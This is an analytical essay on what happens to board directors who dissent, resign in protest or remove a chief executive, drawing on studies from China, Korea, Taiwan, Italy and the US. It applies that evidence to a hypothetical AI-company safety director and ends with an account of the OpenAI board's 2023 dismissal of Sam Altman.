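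The two results may be compatible because Jiang and colleagues compare a dissenter's new seats with those of other directors on the same troubled board, while Du and colleagues compare them with those of independent directors across the market. If a public dispute harms everyone on the board, a dissenter can gain more new seats than the colleagues who voted yes but fewer than directors who weren't involved in the dispute. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Both teams found that dissenters were less likely to keep their current seat. Du and colleagues found this even when they looked only at companies where some director had objected, although that evidence was weaker.

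Du and colleagues also show why investors' approval may not help a director much. When a director objected at one company, shares in other companies where she sat rose about 1.5% relative to what the researchers would otherwise have expected, which suggests that investors valued having her there. But in China controlling shareholders often decide who joins a board, and many of them may prefer a director who makes less trouble. Objectors were more likely than other directors to keep their seats at those other companies if the controlling shareholder had little influence, but this advantage shrank as the shareholder's influence grew.

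Some of the departures may be unrelated to punishment. Ma and Khanna found that 27% of dissents came in the 60 days before either the chair or the dissenting director left, a period that makes up only about 4% of an average director's tenure. Dissent was also more likely once the chair who had appointed the director was gone. The journal version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), argues that directors feel indebted to the person who gave them the seat, so they support that person and speak up when the relationship is ending anyway.

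A director may object because she is leaving, so a count of dissenters who left would exaggerate how often companies push them out. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* found a related pattern after a new Chinese law sharply raised the penalties for failing to detect false accounts. Directors resigned more often, and dissents over financial reporting frequently came before resignations. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge they cannot show that dissent caused the early departures in their sample.

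If directors wait to object until they have nothing left to lose, the low rate of punishment partly reflects their careful timing, and it gives little reassurance to anyone hoping they will object early. In Du and colleagues' data, directors issued 115 of the 138 critical opinions in 2005 and 2006, and only ten from 2008 to 2010. The counts don't show whether directors had learned to keep quiet or companies had stopped bringing proposals likely to cause trouble.

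Outside scrutiny can change directors' incentives. Yuan and Zou studied an experiment in which a quasi-official investor held a small number of shares in selected Chinese companies. Independent directors at those companies began to dissent more than directors elsewhere. Those whom the investor had questioned later lost board seats, so being too passive could also damage a director's career. In July 2023 China's regulator approved what Qiu (2023), in *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms*, calls the first significant reform of the system since 2001, so the older figures may not describe Chinese boards today.

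### What a losing vote can change

In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. Independent directors held only about a third of the seats, so they could rarely block a proposal alone. But because companies had to disclose the votes, people outside the boardroom could react.

Press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dispute. Share prices fell by an average of 2.6% relative to the market over the 21 days around the announcement, and by 3% or more at companies with few institutional investors, whose shareholders had fewer other sources of information. Ma and Khanna, and Du and colleagues, measured falls of only about 1%. In the following year, new bank lending to companies with a dissenting director fell by about 5% of their total assets compared with similar companies, apparently because lenders had become more cautious.

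The regulator reacted most strongly, almost always opening an investigation after a dissent. In June 2004, for example, three independent directors of Ha Ci Company voted against related-party deals initiated by the controlling shareholders. The regulator immediately began an investigation, said the dissent had prompted it, and penalised the company and its chair. In 2016, two independent directors of China National Chemical Engineering voted against several proposals because a project had hidden losses that they said made some of the financial data inaccurate. Zhang writes in *All Relevant Parties Should Be Rational about Independent Directors’ Negative Votes* that their votes drew wide attention from the stock exchange and the press.

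Some of this would have happened without a dissenting vote. Directors may object because they expect an investigation, and the hidden trouble may then explain both the vote and the penalty. Even so, if the share price falls when the dissent is announced, that suggests investors learned something new, so a losing vote can serve as a warning to them.

Dissenters in China also had a selfish reason to issue the warning. When regulators punished a company, they penalised about 44% of its independent directors, but dissenting lowered a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. Colleagues seem to have benefited too, since regulators tended to treat directors on the same board alike if at least one of them had objected. Weller would gain much less protection from dissenting, because in Delaware her colleagues already run little personal risk by voting yes.

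In South Korea, dissent usually changed the decision. Kim and Oh collected 136,071 votes by outside directors on 43,622 proposals, at companies in the country's main index of 200 large firms from 2001 to 2014. Boards rejected, postponed or changed about 1% of all proposals, but they did so for 73% of the proposals on which at least one outside director dissented.

Kim and Oh point to two differences from China. Independent directors held an average of 53% of the seats on the Korean boards, so they could often win. Korean companies also did not have to disclose the votes until they sent out papers for a shareholders' meeting, which made a no vote less useful as a public statement. Korean directors may also have voted no mostly when they already knew that others would join them. If so, the 27% does not show what would happen to a director like Weller if she objected alone.

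Boards whose members differed more in age, length of service and industry experience dissented more and rejected more proposals. Kim and Oh also found that rejecting proposals appeared to raise the value of complex companies and lower the value of those in fast-changing industries, where missing an opportunity can be expensive. AI is among the fastest-changing industries, so investors may well lose money when a safety director wins. However, share value doesn't measure harm to people who own no shares.

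### Disagreement that never becomes a vote

Published votes show only part of what directors do. In the Israeli minutes, 3.3% of decisions were not unanimous, while disputes arose at a far smaller share of board meetings in China. One plausible reason for the gap is that the Israeli minutes were private, though the countries differ in many ways and the Chinese figure counts only independent directors.

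Independent directors in Taiwan rarely publish dissents, even though the law exempts directors from liability for a harmful decision if their dissent is on record. *Dissenting Opinions of Independent Directors in Taiwan* (Chang, 2019) found 161 published dissenting opinions across all listed and publicly traded companies from 2013 to 2017. Taiwanese boards commonly hold an informal meeting before the official one, with no formal minutes and no duty to publish objections, so an independent director who talks management out of a plan there leaves no formal record of her objection. She may also have little hope of winning a vote at the official meeting, since independent directors held a majority on only 11 of the 919 main-exchange boards that had at least two of them.

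In Italy, by contrast, most listed companies have a strong controlling shareholder, but minority investors can put their own candidates on the board. Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2016), in *Dissenting Directors*, collected dissenting votes and resignations there from 2003 to 2016, by both independent and non-independent directors. They expected controlling shareholders to discourage dissent and minority representation to encourage it.

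Marchetti and colleagues also warn against treating every no vote as a sign of integrity. A director may object out of vanity or to serve a private agenda, and constant conflict can destroy trust on the board. The same caution applies to safety, where a director who opposes every launch would record many dissents, but her colleagues would soon learn nothing from them.

### From Chinese listed companies to an AI company's board

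The Chinese figures come from directors who chose to dissent, probably partly because they had less to fear. Directors with established reputations and directors in their final term objected more often, and the established ones faced little extra risk of an early exit. Directors who stayed silent might have suffered more had they objected, so the average penalty among dissenters probably understates the penalty that keeps others quiet. The same-proposal comparison cannot correct for this, because it excludes boards where everyone was too frightened to object.

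Ownership is different too. The state ultimately controlled 63% of listed Chinese companies at the end of 2004 and about 42% in 2012. Dissent was rarer where the state or another large shareholder dominated. A trust or a nonprofit board can shield a safety director from investors, but Ma and Khanna's finding about appointing chairs suggests this may not be enough. If the chief executive suggested Weller to the people who appointed her, she may still feel she owes him something.

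A director's prospects after dissenting also depend on the subject of the dispute. A director who exposes a bad loan guarantee protects investors, and some of them may want her on another board. Weller costs investors money when she delays a profitable model to protect strangers. They might thank her if the delay prevented a disaster, but it would be hard for them to know that it had. Accounts are also covered by established standards and a regulator that knows how to read them. Until there is something similar for dangerous AI capabilities, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether an objection was sound.

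Secrecy probably makes the biggest difference. Most of the benefits that Jiang and colleagues found depend on disclosure, because newspapers, banks, regulators and other boards can respond only to a dissent they know about. If Weller votes no in a closed meeting and loses, her colleagues will see her as difficult, and no one outside the board can credit her for being right. She could face the same risk to her seat as a Chinese dissenter without gaining the reputation that might lead to another board seat.

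Secrecy could also make dissent safer, because a private objection doesn't lower the share price or bring in investigators, so management has less reason to punish it. Ma and Khanna suspect that directors elsewhere dissent more often than in China, because Chinese boards know that a dissent will become public and work harder to settle disputes first. They hoped that researchers would study start-ups and nonprofits, which resemble the leading AI companies much more than a Chinese manufacturer does. Until someone does, we can only guess how large the penalty for dissent is on those boards.

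The Chinese rates can at least replace some of the invented figures in Weller's decision. She valued a delay at 60 points, her seat at 100 and the gain to her reputation at 10, and expected a 50% chance of losing the seat if she was defeated. In China, dissenters left early about 4 percentage points more often than other directors and missed reappointment about 11 points more often, so 15% is a generous estimate of the added risk. Only 8% of disputed proposals failed. With those rates, opposing the launch is worth

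(0.08 × 60) − (0.92 × 0.15 × 100) + 10 = 4.8 − 13.8 + 10 = +1.

The director would narrowly decide to object. If the vote stays secret and she gains no reputation from it, the result is −9 and she keeps quiet. At the Korean rate, where 73% of disputed proposals failed, changed or were delayed, the result is about +40 even if the vote stays secret, and she objects. Her chance of finding allies on the board therefore matters more to her decision than the risk of losing her seat.

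## What happens to directors who resign in protest or remove a chief executive

A director who finds no allies can still leave and say why. Most of what researchers know about such exits in the United States comes from Form 8-K, which listed companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after important events. Item 5.02(a) covers directors who resign or decline to stand for re-election because they disagree with the company about its operations, policies or practices.

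### What a listed company must report

According to Eckstein and Granov's *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (2024), when a director resigns over a disagreement, the company has four business days to file a report. The report must give the date, name her committees, and briefly describe what the company believes led her to leave. The company must also send her a copy. She may respond with a letter saying where she disagrees with the company's account, and the company then has two business days to publish it. When a director leaves without a disagreement, the company only has to report that she left and when.

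The letters can be blunt. In one that a company filed as Exhibit 17, the writer complained that news of the termination came before anyone asked for a resignation, and called the later request "self-serving window-dressing".

From 1979 until August 2004, the SEC required a company to disclose a dispute only if the departing director described it in a letter and asked the company to make it public, according to Gerdes in *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a study of the same name. Since then, a company has had to disclose the dispute if one of its officers knows about it, even if the director writes nothing. The change seems to have made many disputes public. The study, Agrawal and Chen's *Boardroom brawls* (2017), covers 1995 to 2006, and more than 42% of the resignations in an early version of its sample came from the last two years, according to Dewally and Peck's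 *Upheaval in the Boardroom* (2010).

None of this applies to a private AI company until it comes under the SEC's reporting rules, usually by listing its shares. If Weller resigned from a private company, the company would not have to explain her departure or publish her letter. A listed company would have to disclose her resignation within four business days, well before a launch three weeks away.

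### Why most exits look friendly

Eckstein and Granov reviewed 54,404 Form 8-Ks that large American companies in the S&P 500 filed between 2016 and 2024. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives. Only four filings, covering twelve directors, disclosed a disagreement, a rate they report as 0.1%. The total includes executives, so the rate for directors alone must be higher, but it is still very low. They cite an earlier study that found a rate of about 1.6% among independent directors from 2004 to 2012.

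Directors have several reasons to keep a dispute quiet. Other boards may regard someone who protests as a troublemaker, and the protest may expose former colleagues to lawsuits and hostile press coverage. Many directors also own shares that would lose value. In a 2023 survey by the accounting firm BDO, shares and options made up about 63% of directors' pay. The company wants to avoid a lower share price and an SEC investigation, so a neutral statement often suits both sides.

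Two Delaware rulings from 2013 added a legal reason for caution about resigning. At Puda Coal, three independent directors discovered that the chair had transferred most of the company's assets to an affiliate for nothing in return. They resigned instead of suing to recover the assets, which left the chair as the only director. At Fuqi International, directors resigned over two years as management mishandled an investigation by the audit committee. Shareholders sued the former directors of both companies, and the judges refused to dismiss the claims. The Fuqi judge treated the directors who had protested openly the same as those who had left quietly.

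Both rulings came before trial, so neither established that the directors were liable or set out when a resignation becomes a breach of duty. Weller's risk would probably be smaller, because she would leave five other outside directors on the board and she suspects her colleagues of bad judgement, not theft.

Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues also found that independent directors tend to explain their departures with harmless reasons that nobody can check, according to Fordham University's *Benjamin Segal studies independent directors*. Investors seem to know this, since share prices still fall after such resignations.

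It is hard to tell how many friendly exits conceal a dispute. Eckstein and Granov think there are many, because few people give up a well-paid seat for no reason. One of their examples is Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that he would not stand for re-election to its board and mentioned no disagreement. News reports later described disputes with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, over the company's spending on virtual worlds. Other reports said Thiel was leaving to support political candidates, so the disputes may not have been the reason.

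Dewally and Peck's evidence suggests that many quiet exits are ordinary retirements. The directors in their sample who left without any announcement were 64 years old on average, had served nearly 15 years, and mostly left companies whose results were improving. Directors who left in open conflict were about 55 and had served about seven years. A low rate of declared disputes therefore doesn't show that hundreds of directors are hiding disagreements, though it is only weak evidence of harmony.

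### What happens to the company

Agrawal and Chen identified 181 disputes among about 1,100 resignations in which the director had written a letter. Share prices fell significantly when the news came out, according to Gerdes, and fell more when the dispute concerned strategy, financing or managers who put their own interests first. The companies were already performing poorly, and they were more likely than others to lose their stock exchange listing within a year. New directors were more likely to be involved in a dispute, as were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers.

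Dewally and Peck followed companies for a year after an outside director left, using newspaper announcements from 1990 to 2003. They attributed 26 exits to conflict, and in another 26 the director claimed to be too busy. They compared these with 52 companies where a director had left without any announcement. Their definition of conflict is broad. Twelve of the 26 conflict announcements blamed uncooperative management, but seven gave no reason.

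The table shows averages for each group. Share returns are relative to the market.

| | Conflict | Too busy | No announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that made a loss the year before | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Share return, six months before | −17.9% | +3.3% | −9.1% |
| Share return, days around the announcement | −3.1% | +0.7% | – |
| Share return, six months after | +27.9% | −4.4% | −5.0% |
| Share return, twelve months after | +3.6% | −8.4% | −4.1% |
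| Companies that changed top managers within a year | 58% | 33% | 4% |
| Companies that adopted new takeover defences | 35% | 8% | 6% |

Dewally and Peck conclude that public criticism pushes the remaining directors to act and that shareholders benefit. The management changes are the best evidence for this, because the difference between the groups is large and remains after adjusting for the companies' finances and boards. But Dewally and Peck acknowledge that a director may resign because she sees a change of management coming, or may have been blocking it herself.

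The recovery in share prices is much less convincing. It is significant only at the 10% level, and most of it had disappeared after a year. Shares that have fallen a long way often recover somewhat even when no director leaves. Seven of the 26 conflict companies also lost their stock exchange listing, two of them after filing for bankruptcy. For the months without a share price, Dewally and Peck assumed that these companies had matched the market, which probably inflates the average.

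A much larger study suggests that a company's trouble usually starts before the director leaves. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Angie Low and René Stulz studied independent directors who left unexpectedly, whether or not they protested. An early version covered 64,105 outside directors at 10,513 companies from 1989 to 2004, according to Business Ethics' *The Dark Side of Independent Board Members* (2010). After these departures, companies had worse profits and share returns, and were more likely to correct their published accounts and be sued by shareholders.

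Losing a good director might have caused some of this. To test this, the researchers looked at directors who died, since a death has nothing to do with a company's prospects. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble, a result CFA Institute (2017) highlights in its digest of the study. If so, an unexplained exit is a useful warning to investors, but the company loses a well-informed director just when it needs one.

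Outsiders would find such a warning, like a dissenting vote, harder to judge at an AI company, because no corrected financial accounts would later show what the director was worried about.

### What happens to the director's other seats

Cassandra Marshall's *Are Dissenting Directors Rewarded?* (2010) examines 278 departures over disagreements between 1994 and 2006. Eckstein and Granov report that it found a net loss of 85% in board seats over the next five years among directors who resigned in protest. They contrast this with the Chinese voting records, in which dissenters gained seats elsewhere, and suggest that companies value directors who argue from inside the board but avoid those who leave publicly.

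That explanation is plausible, but the two results may differ for other reasons. The studies cover different countries, and the Chinese one compares dissenters with their own colleagues. An American director who resigns in protest has often served on a failing company's board, which can damage her reputation even if she says nothing. To measure how much protesting itself harms her career, researchers would need to know how she would have fared if she had left the same company quietly.

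The figure leaves out directors who left quietly, which could bias it in either direction. As with dissenting votes, those who protest may be the ones with the least to lose, so the figure could understate what a typical director would lose by protesting. But if directors protest only at the worst companies, much of their later loss may come from having served there rather than from protesting.

Dewally and Peck believe that directors protest to protect their reputations. Those who left over conflict were often finance professionals on audit or compensation committees, and many had years of work ahead of them. Staying on the board of a company with suspicious accounts could have hurt their reputations more than a public quarrel. The same concern might lead a safety director to protest a dangerous launch if she expected to be blamed for it, but it would be a reason to keep quiet if she expected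 the launch to succeed.

### Directors who force out a chief executive

Researchers long treated the firing of a chief executive as a sign that the board was doing its job, which implies that directors who remove a poor one should gain respect. But a firing can also show that the board governed badly, because a better board might have hired someone else, acted sooner or had a successor ready. When the retailer J.C. Penney dismissed its chief executive, Ron Johnson, in April 2013, one analyst said the directors should resign too.

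Von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid tested the two readings in *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (2021) by studying outside directors who sat on several boards. If a director helps fire one company's chief executive and later loses support when she stands for re-election at another, the drop probably reflects what the second company's shareholders now think of her, since they had no part in the first company's troubles. The researchers compared the change in these directors' support with the change for directors in the same industry and year who had not helped fire a chief executive.

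Directors who had forced out a chief executive received 1.2 percentage points more votes withheld or cast against them at the next election. That is about a fifth above the average, which works out at roughly 6%. The loss did not reverse later. Several checks support the claim that the firing itself mattered:

- Directors who had left the board shortly before the firing did not lose support.
- Directors whose chief executive had died suddenly did not lose support either, so the extra work of finding a successor was probably not the reason.
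- The loss was almost the same when the comparison was with directors of similar companies that had kept their chief executives.

An extra 1.2 points would not normally unseat a director, although other research links larger protest votes to demotion from committees and fewer offers from other boards. Five years after the firing, the directors held as many board seats on average as before. They had lost seats at the company where the firing happened but replaced them with seats at smaller companies, which usually offer less pay and prestige.

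Earlier studies disagree about whether directors gain or lose board seats after firing a chief executive. Von Meyerinck and colleagues cite work by Farrell and Whidbee, who found that outside directors were more likely to leave after a firing, but that those who stayed were more likely to gain seats on other boards. Ellis and colleagues found that directors involved in a firing ended up with fewer seats on other boards and became more willing to fire underperforming chief executives. Von Meyerinck and colleagues rely mainly on votes because directors sometimes choose to give up seats, which makes seat counts hard to interpret.

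The pattern of lost votes supports the view that a firing exposes a failure. Directors lost support only when the chief executive left because of poor performance, during what are usually a chief executive's most productive years, or without a full succession plan. The loss fell mainly on directors who had been friendly to the chief executive or whose committees were supposed to monitor the chief executive's job, and no group gained support.

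But the study's sample of forced exits probably overrepresents badly handled removals, because it may leave out cases where the board arranged a quiet retirement and had a successor ready.

This evidence doesn't show what would happen to directors who fired a successful chief executive over safety, the reason many people first gave for Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. Shareholders in the study seem to have punished directors for letting poor performance go on too long. They might not have that complaint in a safety dispute, but they could object to an abrupt firing without a successor, and they would have little reason to be grateful while profits were growing. At a company where a trust or nonprofit elects the directors, that body's confidence in them would matter more than shareholders' votes.

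Directors may also have to defend a firing in court. In an April 2026 opinion, a Delaware court described how three directors suspended a chief executive, tried mediation and then fired him. His associates trespassed on company property to rally support, and a campaign's social media account promoted a customer boycott. By the trial, nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to act, but they still had to answer his claim that they had used it in bad faith.

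### Giving up access for publicity

If Weller resigns and explains why, she can warn people outside the company once, but she loses her vote, the board papers and the right to question the head of testing. She would know about the model that is three weeks from launch, but not about the next one. She still couldn't publish the test results.

Eckstein and Granov still consider a public resignation valuable, partly because a director who openly criticises the company while on the board risks a lawsuit for disloyalty. The effect varied widely across their four examples. In one, six directors of the pipeline company Williams resigned in 2016 after losing a vote to remove Alan Armstrong, the chief executive. The shares fell by almost 6% in a week. The company later recruited more independent directors, and the shares rose by nearly half over the following months. But the resignations left Armstrong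 with six fewer opponents on the board. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported them a day before the company disclosed them in its Form 8-K.

The example closest to a safety dispute comes from PG&E, a California power company whose equipment had started fatal wildfires. In 2020, ten directors left after the state's governor demanded a new board and better safety policies. One of them, Dominique Mielle, resigned in protest at how the company was carrying out the governor's plan and at its decision to keep a consulting firm. Newspapers covered the mass departure extensively but her protest very little.

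A director gives up less by resigning if she has already lost her access. Steven Shulman resigned from the board of Walgreens Boots Alliance, a pharmacy company, in 2022 after it declined to classify him as independent. That had kept him out of several meetings, and he felt he could no longer do his duty to shareholders. Weller would also have much less to lose by leaving if her colleagues moved launch decisions to a committee without her.

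A rough calculation shows what Weller gives up if she still has her access. Suppose she expects four worrying launches, including this one. As in the Chinese voting records, each objection has an 8% chance of changing the decision, and each defeat carries a 15% risk of losing her seat. The chance that she loses a vote but stays on the board is then 0.92 × 0.85, or 0.782. If she stays, her chance of changing at least one decision is

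0.08 × (1 + 0.782 + 0.782² + 0.782³) ≈ 0.23.

She should therefore resign now only if her protest has more than a 23% chance of getting someone outside to stop or delay a launch. At the Korean rate of 73% for each objection, staying would give her about a 94% chance. This assumes every launch is equally dangerous. If this launch is much more dangerous than the others are likely to be, she has a stronger case for using her one public warning now.

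If Weller left the board, her successor might know less about testing or be more willing to trust the chief executive. According to a University of Lausanne summary of Yang's study of the Chinese accounting law, the directors who replaced those who resigned seemed less able to monitor management.

A threat to resign may do more good than a resignation, because Weller keeps her access while management decides how to respond. If the threat works, the company delays the launch and files no Form 8-K, and she stays on the board. Researchers mainly see cases where a threat failed or the director never made one, so their data probably understate how much influence the power to resign gives directors.

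## The OpenAI board of 2023

Three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 lost their seats when he returned. Much of the evidence about the dismissal came out in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account of the dismissal was right.

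### How nine directors became six

Nine people sat on the board at the start of 2023. Three were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Three of the six outsiders then left. According to AIPressRoom, the investor Reid Hoffman left in January, Shivon Zilis in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, in July to run for president. The remaining outsiders were Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

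The directors could not agree on replacements. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published extracts from the depositions, the sworn interviews lawyers conducted before the trial. The board had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman stalled, generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and contributed significantly to a deadlock.

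Altman had also tried to remove D'Angelo, one of the outsiders. In April 2023 he emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because Quora sold an app, Poe, that ran on models from OpenAI and its competitors. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora was not training any. Brockman then argued instead that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was confusing the staff. Toner persuaded Altman to raise this with D'Angelo first, and the matter faded. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun to supervise them more actively.

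Toner also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's campaign and expected him to rejoin the board afterwards. Altman dropped the idea when the three outsiders objected. If he had gone ahead, Hurd might have returned to the board feeling he owed the chief executive a favour.

### The votes needed to remove a director

The nonprofit's original bylaws, which accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) as a California charity, made the directors the organisation's "members", a role roughly like that of shareholders in a company. Only the members, not investors or employees, could elect or remove a director. A majority of them could remove one at any time, with or without cause, by signing a document, without holding a meeting or giving notice. Directors also came up for election every year.

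OpenAI must have changed some of these rules by 2023, since the original bylaws allowed at most seven directors. But a simple majority of the nonprofit board could apparently still dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) reports that David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that this was the case until October 2025.

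If simple majorities also still applied to removing directors, the departures changed the arithmetic as follows.

| Board | Outsiders | Executives | Votes for a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 6 | 3 | 5 of 9 |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 4 | 3 | 4 of 7 |
| After Hurd left | 3 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| If Toner had then gone too | 2 | 3 | 3 of 5 |
| After Altman and Brockman lost their seats | 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 |

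The board had three outsiders and three executives, so neither group could pass anything alone, which helps explain the deadlock over new members. Removing any one outsider would have given the executives three votes out of five. Voting together, they could then have elected new directors of their choice and removed the other outsiders. If D'Angelo had left in April, Hurd's departure in July would have given the executives the same majority.

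Sutskever was not a reliable vote for Altman. He testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". On the board of nine, he and the three outsiders who later joined him against Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. Once Hoffman and Zilis had left, the same four people were a majority. The departures removed half the board's outsiders and made it possible to dismiss the chief executive.

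### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how companies and governments can make their promises about AI believable. They contrasted the rush that followed ChatGPT's release with Anthropic's decision to hold back an early version of its chatbot, Claude. Altman complained to her that the criticism was harmful while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI.

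Sutskever also disliked the paper. He testified that he remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask Toner to leave the board, and at least once expressed support for the idea. Soon afterwards, in November, he and Toner were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman.

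There is a reasonable argument for Altman's side. Readers are likely to give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she has inside knowledge, and Toner could have raised her concerns at a board meeting first. But she was an outsider on the board of a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity, and she was writing about her own field of research. A rule against publicly comparing the company with its competitors would stop directors from discussing much of what matters in AI safety.

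Removing Toner would have taken four votes, so even if all three executives agreed, they needed McCauley or D'Angelo. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed that she thought Toner should obviously leave the board. Anyone who believed this would have counted McCauley as the fourth vote. In the models by Warther and by Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, such a belief can decide a vote. The claim reached McCauley, who knew it was untrue, and became one of her reasons for dismissing Altman. He has denied misleading the directors. According to California Insider, he told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings.

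Toner kept her seat until the settlement in November only because there was no fourth vote to remove her. If Weller's company had these bylaws, four of her six colleagues could sign a page removing her for publishing an article, and they would not have to hear her side first.

### Five days in November

The dismissal began when Sutskever approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman, according to her testimony (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, in a form that would disappear, because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman would "find a way to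 make them disappear".

On 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The original bylaws allowed the directors to do this without warning Altman. A board meeting required 48 hours' notice to every director, including him, but a majority of the members could remove him and Brockman from the board in writing. The four remaining directors could then dismiss Altman in writing if they were unanimous. Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the plan. He lost his seat and then quit the company.

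Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), which is based on interviews with about 260 people, describes the next day. According to a retelling in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, 2026), Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel before a Formula One race when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Altman asked how he could help. The public announcement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and gave almost no other explanation.

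Over the weekend the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. By Toner's account, an OpenAI lawyer also told the directors that they had to resign at once, because they would breach their legal duties if the company fell apart. That legal claim was doubtful, since the nonprofit's purpose did not require the company to survive, but it could still frighten directors who might have to defend themselves in court.

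On the Saturday or Sunday, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that Toner seemed the most supportive and that he was very unhappy about the idea. He didn't know which side had suggested it. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles, but they gave Toner's critics a reason to reinterpret her praise of Anthropic. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about her past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with personal ties to Anthropic's leaders.

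Murati was trying to bring Altman back, and on Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to the entire staff. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.

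On 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board. Altman did not get his seat back until March 2024.

With Altman and Brockman off the board, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining votes, so Sutskever's change of sides was not why they lost. They could have refused to rehire Altman and remained in charge of the nonprofit, though it might have had few employees left.

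### Whether the dispute was about safety

Toner has said that no single event caused the dismissal. At the trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her testimony that the directors had learned about the launch from social media. They also found out that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up fund, after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner. Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in the company.

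Much of the alleged dishonesty nevertheless concerned safety. A lawyer read McCauley a list of six incidents, and she agreed each had contributed to the decision. Three involved an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Altman had said this board had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that OpenAI's lawyers considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary. He had also not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the safety board's review. The other three incidents were the ChatGPT launch, the delay in appointing a safety expert, and the claim about McCauley's view of Toner.

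Murati supported the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she testified that Altman had told her the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review, and that she did not believe him. But the directors' evidence was weaker than the length of the memo suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had relied on Murati's account of this episode, had not asked the lawyer concerned, and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

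OpenAI's account is based on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond.

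The company published only this summary, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the safety board incidents. Taylor and Summers oversaw the review and chose the firm, according to OpenAI (2023). Both had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back. McCauley testified that she doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, and recalled that he had mentioned his long acquaintance with Altman when D'Angelo interviewed him for a seat months earlier. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. The findings did not entirely favor Altman, since WilmerHale accepted that the old board had described its reasons accurately.

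The review and McCauley's testimony are compatible if the directors did not think any particular product was dangerous but no longer believed they would find out if one was. That is a serious problem for a safety director, because Weller can't judge a launch if the chief executive misstates which tests the company has finished. It is also hard to explain to employees, because the evidence is private conversations, with no alarming test result to show them.

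### Why the decision did not hold

One explanation is that the directors prepared badly and then said too little. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors could interview, but he could not recall any discussion of whether to interview them. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Even the board's statement on the Sunday, when the revolt was well under way, referred only to Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", without examples.

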